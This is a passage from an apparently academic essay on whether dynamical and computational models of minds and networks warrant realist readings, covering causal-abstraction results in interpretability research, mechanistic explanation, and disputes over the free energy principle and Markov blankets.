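| Share of a typical path's steps spent below 0.1 | 10% | about 20% |

Translation preserves the number of cycles of each length and the order in which a path visits corresponding states. It also preserves entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable histories grows. Here that number doubles with every step, because any string of Ls and Rs can occur. Translation does not preserve distances. In the tent map, 0 and 0.1 are farther apart than 0.46 and 0.54, but in the logistic map the states corresponding to 0 and 0.1 are much closer together than those corresponding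 to 0.46 and 0.54.

What a realist may believe depends on whether anyone can measure the variables. If x is the size of an insect population as a fraction of some maximum, someone can count the insects and find that x is 0.345. Then y is calculated from x, much as pH is calculated from the concentration of hydrogen ions. Chemists use pH and still accept that there is a fact about the concentration. Both equations are true of the insects without contradiction, because one is about gaps in x and the other is about gaps in y. It would be a mistake to treat either set of gaps as the only correct distances between the population's states.

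If nobody can measure the variables independently, a realist has reason to believe only what all the translations share, which is structural realism with a definite list of structures. The list includes recovery rates if every translation is smooth in both directions. Replacing φ in the finger equation with another variable through such a formula leaves the slope at antiphase unchanged, so a small deviation still dies away at the rate 4b − a. The formula linking the two maps is not smooth in reverse at 0, which is why a tiny gap there doubles in one map and quadruples in the other. A realist about recovery rates therefore has to rule out formulas that aren't smooth in both directions, but doesn't have to insist on φ.

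### What modellers hold still

The philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen point out that, before any translation, someone who writes a dynamical model has to decide which quantities to treat as changing, which to hold fixed, and which to treat as already at equilibrium. They think philosophers have overlooked this choice because van Gelder drew attention to the smoothness of the equations instead.

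Their first example is the steam governor. The equation for the arms treats the engine's speed, ω, as a fixed number, even though the governor's purpose is to change that speed. Van Gelder justified this by temporarily disconnecting the arms from the valve. With ω fixed, one can calculate the angle at which the arms would rest. A second equation then lets ω vary with the valve. Weinberger and Allen call such models hybrids because the same quantity is constant in one part and variable in another. Beer and Williams did something similar when they froze their agent's sensory input to find where its network would settle.

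Modellers usually make this choice by timescale. If a quantity changes very slowly compared with the process of interest, they hold it fixed, and if it adjusts very quickly, they assume that it has already reached equilibrium. To see how much error the second assumption introduces, suppose x moves towards a target at a rate of k times its distance from it, while the target moves at a steady speed v. After a short time, x follows the target at a constant distance of v/k. If k is 10 per second and the target moves at 0.1 units per second, x trails it by a hundredth of a unit, so assuming that x is always on target introduces little error. If the target moves at 10 units per second, x trails by a whole unit, and the assumption may be useless.

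The modeller therefore makes the choice, but how much error it brings depends on the system. An experimenter can measure k and v and find that a simplification was bad. The finger model, for example, treats the wagging speed as fixed, although the experimenter is gradually raising it. This is reasonable while the fingers recover from disturbances much faster than the speed changes. But recovery slows near the threshold, so the approximation is worst where the switch occurs. The fingers can stay in antiphase for a while after antiphase has stopped being an attractor.

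Choosing a timescale makes the claim more specific but no less objective. A glacier is solid under a walker's boot and flows over decades, and both statements are true if one specifies the period. Similarly, "antiphase is an attractor" is a claim about how the fingers behave over some seconds at a given speed. Two modellers who pick different timescales may list different attractors for the same brain without disagreeing.

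Weinberger and Allen's point is a stronger objection to one of van Gelder's arguments. In 1995 he argued that because the governor's changes are smooth and simultaneous, any division of its operation into steps would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen reply that smoothness is a feature of the mathematics, and that a dynamical model depends on choices about representation as much as any other model does. A system's equations may not settle whether it has separable parts or stages.

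### Any algorithm in almost any network

Artificial networks let researchers test how contrived a description can be while still matching a system's real inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms trained networks use, often rely on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

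In a task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), for example, a network receives two pairs of objects. It must output "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. One candidate algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two answers. Suppose that in one run the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct output is "no". The experimenter replaces the part of the activation vector that supposedly holds the answer about the first pair with the same part from another run, in which the first pair doesn't match, and lets the network finish. The algorithm would now compare two mismatches and output "yes". If the network does too, the test counts as a success. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over many such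 swaps.

The network need not encode its answer about the first pair in particular units. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's inner variable. They make the swap in the new list and then convert it back into activations. Most studies use only linear maps that rotate or reflect the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

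Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activation vector at any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have an activation vector that leads to it. The network must be large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order. They argue that these assumptions are roughly true of real networks, though they mention exceptions.

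The proof works, roughly, because an unrestricted map can serve as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input from the vector and assign the value the algorithm's variable would have. A swap usually produces a combination that no ordinary run contains, and the map can translate that combination into any activation vector that gives the required output. Putnam's argument about rocks also relies on an unrestricted map, but it requires a distinct physical state for every moment instead of a distinct activation vector for every input.

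The algorithms in the theorem contain no loops, but one can write any fixed number of steps of a dynamical rule as a loop-free chain of variables, so the result threatens dynamical descriptions of networks too. It also shows that the better reply to Putnam was inadequate, because tying a description to real inputs and outputs, and requiring interventions to have the right effects, still leaves the states in between almost entirely open.

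The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. On the task with four objects, their most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a small untrained network. They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

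An untrained model has no algorithm for finding out who received the gift, so the map must be supplying it here. But not every attempt succeeded. An algorithm for the four-object task that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small, since a suitable map can exist without anyone being able to find it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique by the standards that interpretability researchers already use. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation, and in every case more than one met the standards. Several circuits (subsets of the network's units and connections) reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit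 had several interpretations. Several algorithms aligned causally with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different parts of its activation space.

These explanations need not all be rivals. Take the function "exactly one of A and B is true". One algorithm checks whether at least one is true and then whether both are. Another checks for "A without B" and then for "B without A". A network that keeps track of both inputs may hold all four intermediate answers in some form, so each algorithm could describe something in it. Chrisley made this point about minds, noting that a person can be happy that it is Friday and also believe that it is raining. Several descriptions of one system are a problem only if they conflict. They do conflict if one researcher says that a network gets its answer through a certain circuit *and no other*, and a second researcher says the same about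 a different circuit. (It is a separate matter that networks trained on one task can solve it in different ways.)

### Which mappings to allow

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues report that this avoids the triviality result. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to perfect alignment only after training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But they know of no principled reason why networks should store everything linearly, and they cite evidence that some networks do not. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the network, so it may have learned part of the task itself. A general rule requiring linearity would serve realists badly, because it would exclude relative phase, their best example. Relative phase is not a linear function of the fingers' positions and velocities, since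 finding a finger's phase requires calculating an angle from them.

Simplicity is a more promising requirement, but people mean different things by it. Millhouse measures it by the length of the program that interprets the system. Researchers can compare the programs they have, even though, as Mulhauser had warned, no general procedure can find the shortest description of something. A more serious problem is that the diver's watch meets Millhouse's criterion, because "solve the finger equation from j for t minutes" is a very short instruction.

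The watch example is suspicious because the instruction involves so much work. The longer the watch has run, the longer the stretch of the equation one has to solve to find φ, whereas an experimenter gets the phase of real fingers from a brief recording and a subtraction, however long the fingers have been moving. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, suggests a test of this kind, that a mapping should be simple relative to the computation it attributes to the system. If finding the mapped state takes as much work as running the computation, the computing has been done in the mapping. This test works well for laborious rules but is weaker for rules with an easy solution, such as steady halving, where a formula gives the answer for any time directly.

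A mapping should also work in cases that weren't used to construct it. Putnam's mapping covers 12:00 to 12:07 and implies nothing about 12:08. One could extend it minute by minute, but Chrisley points out that it would then predict nothing, because nobody could say in advance which physical condition would count as A. Maps of neural networks can fail in a similar way. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But on new inputs with familiar names, their maps worked well even for untrained models, so how much a test on new cases shows depends on how much they differ from the old ones.

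None of these requirements has a natural cut-off. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They note that an earlier debate about probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network, ended without agreement on the same question. But a realist may not need a cut-off, because comparisons are often informative enough. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training and even before training began, so its success is no evidence about the model. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training, so the model itself must have changed in a way that made a simpler map possible.

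Relative phase meets these standards well. Experimenters can calculate it easily, they defined it without using the finger equation, and it continued to behave as the equation predicts when they disturbed the fingers and tried other limbs. The same standards would not help anyone choose between the tent map and the logistic map, since the formula that links them is simple and works for every state. Neither map is a truer description than the other, because whatever makes one equation true of a system also makes the other true.

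## Whether dynamical models explain or only describe

A description can be true and uncontrived without explaining anything. "The office kettle boils at four every afternoon" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the kettle boils then. Philosophers known as mechanists make this objection to many dynamical models. They can accept that relative phase changes as the finger equation describes and still deny that the equation explains why the fingers switch.

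### The mapping requirement

For these philosophers, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon. One of Carl Craver's examples is a nerve cell releasing a chemical signal. An electrical pulse opens channels in the cell's membrane, which lets calcium flow in. The calcium sets off a chain of protein reactions that makes a small sac of transmitter fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap outside.

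Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism behind it. Their requirement, which Gervais (2015) quotes in full in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, is that the model's variables correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. The mapping can be partial, so a rough sketch of a mechanism explains a little.

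Kaplan and Craver's argument starts from the failure of Carl Hempel's theory that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law and the conditions at the time. That theory makes explaining almost the same as predicting, but a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. One can also work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the shadow doesn't make the pole that tall. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) reports their further point that irrelevant details spoil an explanation but leave a prediction as accurate as before. Something other than predictive success must therefore make a model explanatory, and they think it is information about causes and mechanisms. This information also shows people where to intervene if they want to control the system.

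The finger equation does badly by this standard. Relative phase and wagging speed are both features of the behaviour to be explained. No nerve, muscle or brain region corresponds to φ, and no interaction between such parts corresponds to the sine terms. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the equation redescribes the behaviour in compact mathematical form. If someone asks why the fingers switch, "because antiphase stops being stable at that speed" can sound like a restatement of the question. Kelso and his colleagues later recorded brain activity during the task and modelled its relation to the movements. A mechanist can take this as a sign that there was still something to explain.

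The finger model differs from a barometer because intervening on its variables changes the behaviour it describes. Pushing a finger changes the relative phase, and the coordination then develops from the new value roughly as the equation predicts. Changing the speed changes how stable antiphase is. Pushing a barometer's needle, by contrast, has no effect on the weather. The equation therefore describes the kind of dependence that experimenters look for when they study causes. The mechanist's complaint is better limited to the claim that the equation describes causal dependence at the level of behaviour without showing how the parts of the body produce it.

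### Explanation by general law

Van Gelder had already answered a version of this objection in 1998. He wrote that dynamical accounts of cognition are closely akin to accounts of how the planets move, which are among the best examples of scientific explanation. Some dynamical models are poor ones that merely fit a curve to the data, but this isn't because they are dynamical.

The comparison with Newton's model of the solar system supports his argument less than he thought. Newton's model comes close to meeting the mapping requirement because its variables are the positions and velocities of the sun and planets, which are the parts of the solar system, and gravity is an interaction between those parts. The finger equation looks more like Kepler's laws, which described the shape and timing of the orbits decades before Newton explained them.

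Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, defend explanation by law more directly. They use an example that mechanists had used, the daily rhythms of living things. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* produces messenger RNA, from which the cell makes a protein, PER. As PER builds up, it enters the nucleus and shuts the gene down. The protein then breaks down, and the gene becomes active again. PER levels lag messenger RNA levels by about eight hours, and the whole loop takes about a day. This explanation is mechanistic because it identifies parts and describes how they act on one another.

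Stepp and colleagues offer a model with no such parts. One system, x, follows its own rule and drives another system, y:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y_τ)

Here f and g describe how each system behaves on its own, k is the strength of the coupling, and y_τ is the value that y had a fixed time τ ago. The coupling term is zero when y_τ equals the current value of x. If f and g are the same, y then already has the value that x will reach after a further time τ. If τ is two hours, y runs two hours ahead of x, although nothing in y stores a forecast of x. The lead is less exact when f and g differ. Stepp and colleagues call this *strong anticipation*, and suggest that organisms may anticipate dawn in the same way, without an inner representation of the time of day.

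In one simulation, they held the driving system at zero partway through to imitate constant darkness. The driven rhythm died away, abruptly or gradually depending on the strength of the coupling. Biologists see both kinds of fading in some plants, bacteria and pigeons that they isolate from the cycle of day and night. The simulated rhythm also took time to adjust when a driver with a different phase took over, much as travellers do after flying across time zones.

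Stepp and colleagues argue that a dynamical model explains behaviour by showing that it was to be expected, given a law-like principle and local conditions. Such a model also covers untried cases, and the best models unify different phenomena, as the finger equation does when small changes extend it to speech or to pairs of people. Gervais wants to defend models of this kind, but thinks none of these virtues is enough to make them explanatory. Debris on a beach can be used to predict how high the next tide will come, but it doesn't explain the tide's height. Showing that a law covers untried cases doesn't explain why the law holds, and fitting an equation to a second system doesn't by itself explain the behaviour of the first.

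Gervais proposes that these models explain by giving scientists understanding, in the sense that philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks developed. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see the general character of its consequences without doing exact calculations. Anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see why heating it raises the pressure on its container. Similarly, anyone who grasps the equations for x and y can see that one driver could set the pace for many bodily rhythms, and that rhythms with different delays would run ahead of the driver by different amounts.

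This seems right about what the model offers, but it gives a realist very little support. Gervais's example of an intelligible theory is a 1954 proposal that a lack of serotonin causes certain mental disorders, and he stresses that it gave its proposers understanding before anyone had confirmed it. A false theory can therefore be intelligible too. Gervais allows that one may deny that understanding is enough for explanation. If it isn't enough, the strong anticipation model is more than a description but may be less than an explanation.

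### Explaining why the details don't matter

Mechanists ask why the same equation should hold for such different systems. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross answers with the philosopher Robert Batterman's idea of a minimal model, which leaves out most of what distinguishes one system from another. Such a model explains the systems' shared behaviour because the omitted details have been shown to make no difference to that behaviour.

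Ross's example concerns nerve cells that can fire very slowly when their input is only just strong enough to make them fire at all. These cells differ widely in the channels in their membranes. But the mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that detailed models of such cells all reduce, close to the threshold, to one simple equation. In suitable units it is

dx/dt = I + x²

where I is the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. The cell fires when x shoots off towards infinity, and x then starts again from minus infinity. One such trip takes a time of π/√I. With I at 0.01 the pulses come 31.4 time units apart, and with I at 0.04 they come 15.7 apart, so four times the excess input doubles the rate of firing. As I shrinks towards zero, the firing becomes as slow as one likes. If I is negative, x can settle at a fixed point, and the cell stays silent.

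A complete list of the channels in one cell would explain how that cell fires, but a hundred such lists would not by themselves explain why a hundred different cells slow down in the same way. The reduction to one equation does explain this, although x corresponds to no particular part of any cell. Kaplan and Craver's requirement therefore seems too strict, at least for questions about what different systems have in common. *Model and World*, a Washington University dissertation whose examining committee Craver chaired, similarly argues that the requirement excludes models that do explain.

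The finger equation can be read in the same way. Several couplings between the fingers, though not all, lead to this equation, which helps explain why pairs as different as two fingers and two people behave alike. A mechanist can fairly object that nobody could have learned this without models of the separate fingers. Even if a minimal model's variables don't map onto the parts, modelers may need facts about mechanisms to show what the model can safely leave out.

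### Bechtel's alliance

William Bechtel, a leading mechanist, suggested in a 1998 commentary on van Gelder that the mechanistic and dynamical approaches naturally complement each other. He thought mechanists could explain how higher-level variables are built out of lower-level ones, which van Gelder had left vague. Mechanists take a system apart, find out what each part does, and work out how the arrangement of the parts lets the whole do something that no part does alone. For example, a pathway in the brain may carry out a cognitive function, while the cells in it only send pulses and structures inside those cells only supply them with energy. A modeller can use knowledge of the parts to choose which quantities to treat as variables, and use the tools of dynamics to follow those quantities over time.

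Mechanists set some of the terms of this alliance. In 2011 Bechtel and David Kaplan called the strong anticipation model empty until someone specifies which parts and operations of the body do the coupling. Without those details, they wrote, the model shows only how anticipation could work.

Some dynamical models do specify parts. Zednik (2011) discusses a model of a well-known error in babies. A baby who has found a toy at place A several times will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy at B. Esther Thelen and her colleagues modelled this with a field of activity in which the baby plans a reach. The field combines what the baby sees with its memory of earlier reaches, and the error occurs when the memory outweighs the new sight. Zednik argues that these equations describe the components of a mechanism and how they work together. He makes the same case for one of Beer's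 simulated agents, whose mechanism extends across its nervous system, body and surroundings. However, he classes Kelso's finger model as an explanation by law.

Gervais thinks Zednik draws the line too sharply, because Thelen's equations also yield predictions about reaching, as a law would. On Gervais's view, a dynamical model becomes mechanistic when someone adds an interpretation that ties its variables to parts. The difference is then how much a modeller commits to, so the finger model could become mechanistic too.

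Golonka and Wilson, in *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, insist that a mechanistic model must represent the real parts and operations, not just the functions those parts perform. Their example is the psychologist Geoffrey Bingham's model of rhythmic coordination. It treats each limb as an oscillator that responds to the perceived motion of the other, and the link between them depends on how well the person can perceive relative phase. The familiar pattern of results appears only when the limbs move along parallel lines, which is indirect evidence that people perceive relative phase from the relative direction of the two movements. If this is correct, antiphase is less stable partly because people perceive it less clearly. The finger equation does not include this explanation but is consistent with it.

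### Realism without mechanism

Williams and Drayson argue that, in the case of Bayesian models, realists need not side with the mechanists, and people content with a model that ignores mechanisms need not be instrumentalists. Bayesian models treat perception and reasoning as the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. Philosophers often call these models instrumentalist if they relate only a mind's inputs to its outputs, and realist if they describe how the brain gets from one to the other. Williams and Drayson think that each kind allows either reading.

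Their argument relies on the philosopher Stathis Psillos's criterion that something is real if it plays an indispensable part in explaining well-established phenomena. The explanation doesn't have to be causal, and its posits don't have to be concrete objects. A model that leaves out the mechanism can therefore support realism if it explains the phenomena. Leaving the hardware unspecified doesn't misdescribe it or imply any doubt that it exists. Conversely, a scientist can use a model full of inner processes while only talking *as if* the brain went through them.

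Dynamical models seem to fill all four places:

| | Realist reading | Instrumentalist reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the mechanism | The finger equation, for someone who believes that relative phase really does return to antiphase at the rate it gives | The strong anticipation model, for someone who predicts daily rhythms with it but doubts that any organism contains the delayed coupling |
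| The model describes a mechanism | The fruit-fly clock, for a biologist who believes that PER shuts down its own gene | The nerve-impulse equations of 1952, for their authors |

In the last case, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations treat the flow of potassium through a nerve's membrane as if four particles all had to be in position before a path opened. If each particle is in position with probability n, a path is open with probability n⁴. The equations fitted very well, yet Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the fit was no evidence for the mechanism they had imagined. Biologists later found that potassium channels consist of four similar protein units, so a realist reading now looks much more plausible than it did then.

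This example also shows a limit to the argument. Kaplan and Craver require that a model's variables actually correspond to parts. Anyone who accepts that a model meets this requirement already believes much of what a realist believes, which leaves little room for an instrumentalist reading. The bottom-right cell of the table is possible only if "mechanistic" refers to what a model describes, whether or not the description is correct.

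A more serious difficulty affects the top row. Williams and Drayson say that a model without a mechanism deserves a realist reading because it can explain, but Kaplan and Craver deny that such a model can explain. If the mechanists are right, Psillos's criterion no longer supports believing in the posits of these models, and the two disputes are less independent than Williams and Drayson claim.

The mechanist objection threatens realism mainly about variables that nobody can measure independently. Experimenters can measure and disturb relative phase, so they can find out whether its equation is true without first deciding whether it explains anything. A statement such as "the barometer fell before the storm" can likewise be true without explaining the storm. But the main reason to believe in the valences in Decision Field Theory is that they would explain people's choices, and that reason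 disappears if the theory only redescribes those choices.

### What a missing mechanism would show

Craver, a mechanist, separates whether a model describes how a system possibly or actually works from whether it is a sketch or complete. A model can therefore be accurate in what it includes but leave much out, or be very detailed but wrong. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, takes up this distinction and argues that models of the mind can meet the standards for good explanations without being mechanistic.

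A model that doesn't map onto a mechanism may be false. If physiologists showed that nothing in the brain or body builds up as preferences do in Decision Field Theory, the theory would describe a process that doesn't exist. It might still predict choices, but only an instrumentalist could accept the theory on that basis.

The failure may also mean that a model is incomplete. According to Meyer (2021), who disputes the charge, mechanists usually argue that dynamical explanations remain incomplete unless they are reduced to mechanisms. The charge seems fair but mild for the finger equation, which takes the fall in b/a as given. A fuller account would explain that fall.

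Barack (2021) argues instead that the targets of some models in cognitive neuroscience are dynamical systems distinct from mechanisms. On this view, looking for a part that corresponds to φ is a mistake, like looking for the part of an orchestra that corresponds to its tempo. The view fits coordination between two people especially well, because relative phase belongs to neither of them alone. But such a system still depends on parts, and while Barack's view explains why the variables need not match those parts one by one, it leaves open how the parts give rise to the system.

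Experiments on the parts could help tell these cases apart. Suppose an experimenter alters something in a person's nerves or muscles. If the coordination then develops differently even with the same starting φ and the same a and b, the equation is false, because it makes the change in φ depend only on those three quantities. If the alteration works by changing a or b, the equation is incomplete. If the coordination carries on as before, the altered detail was irrelevant to what the equation is about.

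Each of these results probably applies to some part of the finger model. The model should be false where the size of the movements changes quickly, and it is incomplete because it doesn't explain why b/a falls as the fingers move faster. But the nerves and muscles that link one person's hands seem irrelevant to the model's two stable patterns, because the same patterns also appear when two people coordinate their movements.

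## The dispute over the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a dynamical description with a far wider scope than the finger equation, which describes one kind of movement. He applies this description, the free energy principle, to anything that keeps its form while its surroundings disturb it, from a cell to a brain. According to the principle, the internal states of such a thing change as if they were working out what is happening outside it. Friston often uses phrases like "as if" and "appears to", and philosophers disagree about whether a realist may drop them.

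### From rolling downhill to inferring

Imagine a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. Let x be the marble's distance from the bottom, and suppose that it obeys

dx/dt = −x + noise

The marble soon reaches a steady state, in which it keeps moving but the share of time it spends at each distance no longer changes. If the noise has a suitable strength, that share is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The *surprise* of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so here it is x²/2 plus a constant. The slope of the surprise at x is x, and apart from the noise, the marble always moves down this slope.

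The marble doesn't expect anything. We worked out the probabilities from its motion, so it is no wonder that the motion fits them. The same goes for two fingers jittering around antiphase, and for a large class of noisy systems with a steady state. (With more than one variable, part of the motion may also circle around the slope, as a walker can follow a contour line around a hill.)

To get from here to inference, Friston divides a system's states into four groups. For someone watching a bird, the bird's position is external, activity in the retina is sensory, the state of the eye muscles is active, and activity in the visual cortex is internal. Internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active states, which together form the boundary. The boundary must also be a *Markov blanket*: once one knows the boundary states, the internal states give no further information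 about the external ones. With I for internal, E for external and B for boundary states, this means that

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) p(E | B)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to reasoning with probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain the idea with a burglar alarm. Four of their variables are enough here: whether there is a burglar, whether the alarm rings, whether a neighbour called John has an attack of tinnitus, and whether John phones. Suppose John has no tinnitus tonight. The alarm rings on 90% of nights with a burglar and 10% of nights without one, and John phones on 80% of nights when it rings and 5% when it doesn't. A burglar then raises the chance of a call from 12.5% to 72.5%. But once we know the alarm is ringing, the chance is 80% whether or not there is a burglar. The alarm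 and the tinnitus form the Markov blanket of John's call.

The last ingredient is free energy. An animal can't calculate the surprise of its sensory states, because that would take complete knowledge of its surroundings. Statisticians get around the same problem with a quantity that is never smaller than surprise:

F = −ln p(B) + D

Here D measures how far a belief about the external states is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and it is zero when the two agree. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and the probability of a rustle caused by a mouse is 0.4 and of one caused by the wind is 0.1. The total probability of a rustle is then 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. An animal that thinks mouse and wind equally likely has a free energy of 0.92. If it moves to the correct belief, 80% for the mouse, its free energy falls to 0.69. Lowering free energy therefore improves the belief, and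 the animal can lower its free energy further by acting to meet less surprising sensations.

Each state of the boundary has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If these correspond one to one, an observer can read the internal state as an estimate of the external one. Under several further conditions, the estimates then descend the free energy gradient, at least on average. If the mathematics is right, such a system *can be described as* inferring. A realist concludes that it does infer, much as van Gelder moved from what agents are "best described as" to what they are.

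### Blankets on the map and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues found published work that moves from describing a system with a Markov blanket to treating the blanket as a real part of the system, sometimes within two pages. In 2018, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which commits them to little. On the next page, they wrote that the very existence of a system depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket something an organism must keep to survive. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to mistaking the contour lines on a map for features of the landscape, such as rivers. They call the statistician's tool a *Pearl blanket* and the supposed boundary in the world a *Friston blanket*.

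They trace the change to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift in a fluid, attracting and repelling each other at short range, and a third of them can't exert electrochemical forces on the rest. Once the particles have clumped together, Friston records in a table which ones affect which others electrochemically. He picks the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, uses the table to find their blanket, and labels everything else external. The blanket looks like a cell membrane around the eight particles when it is coloured in.

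The resemblance is less impressive given how the blanket was identified. The forces act only at short range, so whatever is connected to a central clump will lie around it. Friston also chose the number eight and left the mechanical forces out of the table, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different blanket. The blanket is still not a fiction, because a fixed procedure applied to a fixed set of particles has a definite result. But the result depends partly on the procedure, and calling it *the* boundary of the clump requires an argument that the mathematics doesn't supply.

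Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Pearl blankets are useful but philosophically uninteresting, while Friston blankets need extra premises about the structure of reality. Some commentators found this distinction too sharp. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two readings. *Nothing but a useful tool?* (2022) argues that instrumentalism about blankets is more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. *There is no "inference within a model"* denies that either kind of blanket can determine where a mind ends.

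### Andrews and van Es

A more radical instrumentalist could deny that the principle is a claim at all. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews 2021) separates a model's structure, which is mathematics, from its construal, which links the mathematics to something in the world. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote a pair of equations for the concentrations of reacting chemicals. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. The two models had the same structure, and only their construals linked it to chemicals or fish.

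Andrews proposes using the name "free energy principle" only for the mathematical structure. In this sense, the principle has no empirical content and is neither true nor false, so asking whether it is true of brains is a category mistake, like asking whether Conway's Game of Life is true. Models built on it can be true or false, and scientists must judge each one separately. This explains how people have used the same principle to argue both that the mind is confined to the brain and that it isn't.

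The proposal removes the principle, but not the models, from the dispute between realists and instrumentalists. It also protects the principle less than it may seem to, because mathematics without empirical content can still contain mathematical errors, and some critics set out to show that the principle's mathematics does.

On the usual account of the free energy principle, an animal has a model of its surroundings. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) argues that this mistakes a scientist's model of the animal and its surroundings for a model that the animal has. Even if a scientist can describe a bacterium with a probability distribution over sugar levels, it doesn't follow that the bacterium uses that distribution for anything. Van Es is an instrumentalist about such models but accepts that they capture real statistical relations between organism and environment. In *Free-Energy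 Principle, Computationalism and Realism*, van Es and Hipolito (2020) go further and call the realist reading incoherent.

Andrews agrees with van Es's conclusion but not with the argument for it. Van Es assumes that anything worth calling a model must represent something, and argues that an organism's supposed model can't. Andrews points out that in this literature a "generative model" is only a joint probability distribution over causes and sensations, so nobody needs to show that it represents in the way a scientist's model does. But a realist gains less by showing that animals have a model in this weaker sense.

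### The literalist fallacy

The realists' main reply is that realism does not require models to be literally true. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson reconstruct the instrumentalist argument roughly as the claim that realism about these models is false because it requires them to be literally true, and they distort their targets. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson answer that a realist can hold that a model is partly or approximately true. They call inferring instrumentalism from the lack of a literal match the *literalist fallacy*, and they attribute the mistake to an impoverished idea of what realism is.

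Kirchhoff and colleagues compare the blanket to Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine. Carnot knew that no real engine is fully reversible, yet physicists learned something true about real engines from his ideal one. Likewise, a blanket could indirectly represent an organism's boundary without being that boundary, an option that Bruineberg and colleagues leave out. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat inference the same way, drawing on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who holds that a brain literally performs approximate inference if its states come close to those that exact inference would produce, whether or not it calculates with probabilities.

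Kirchhoff and colleagues defend the assumption of a steady state in the same way. Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios had objected that living things have histories, so even the range of states open to them changes. Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that body temperature, for instance, keeps returning to about 36.5 degrees, and that this is close enough to a steady state.

The reply is logically sound, as it was for the finger model's simplifications. But rebutting an argument against realism gives no reason to accept realism, and Kirchhoff and colleagues claim only that realism is "a live and tenable option". They quote the philosopher Ronald Giere's warning that anything resembles anything else in some way, so a claim of resemblance has to specify in which respects and how closely. For the free energy principle, that means asking how closely real systems meet its conditions.

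### Four variables that break the rule

The derivation starts from the wiring, in which internal and external states affect each other only through the boundary. Earlier presentations assumed that this wiring guarantees a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that it doesn't by building a system with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each variable falls back towards zero like the marble, with equal noise, and responds with a strength of −2/3 to the variables that the wiring lets affect it.

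If the boundary were a blanket, the external and internal variables would be uncorrelated whenever one held the sensory and active variables fixed. In fact a correlation of about 0.15 remains. Both variables carry traces of what the boundary was doing a moment ago, and the boundary's present state no longer shows all of that. One can repeat the calculation with weaker influences:

| System | Do the internal and external variables affect each other directly? | Correlation left when the boundary is fixed |
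|---|---|---|
| Required wiring, strength −2/3 | No | 0.15 |
| Required wiring, strength −1/3 | No | 0.05 |
| Required wiring, strength −1/6 | No | 0.01 |
| Forbidden links added at about −0.08, the rest at −1/2 | Yes | 0 |
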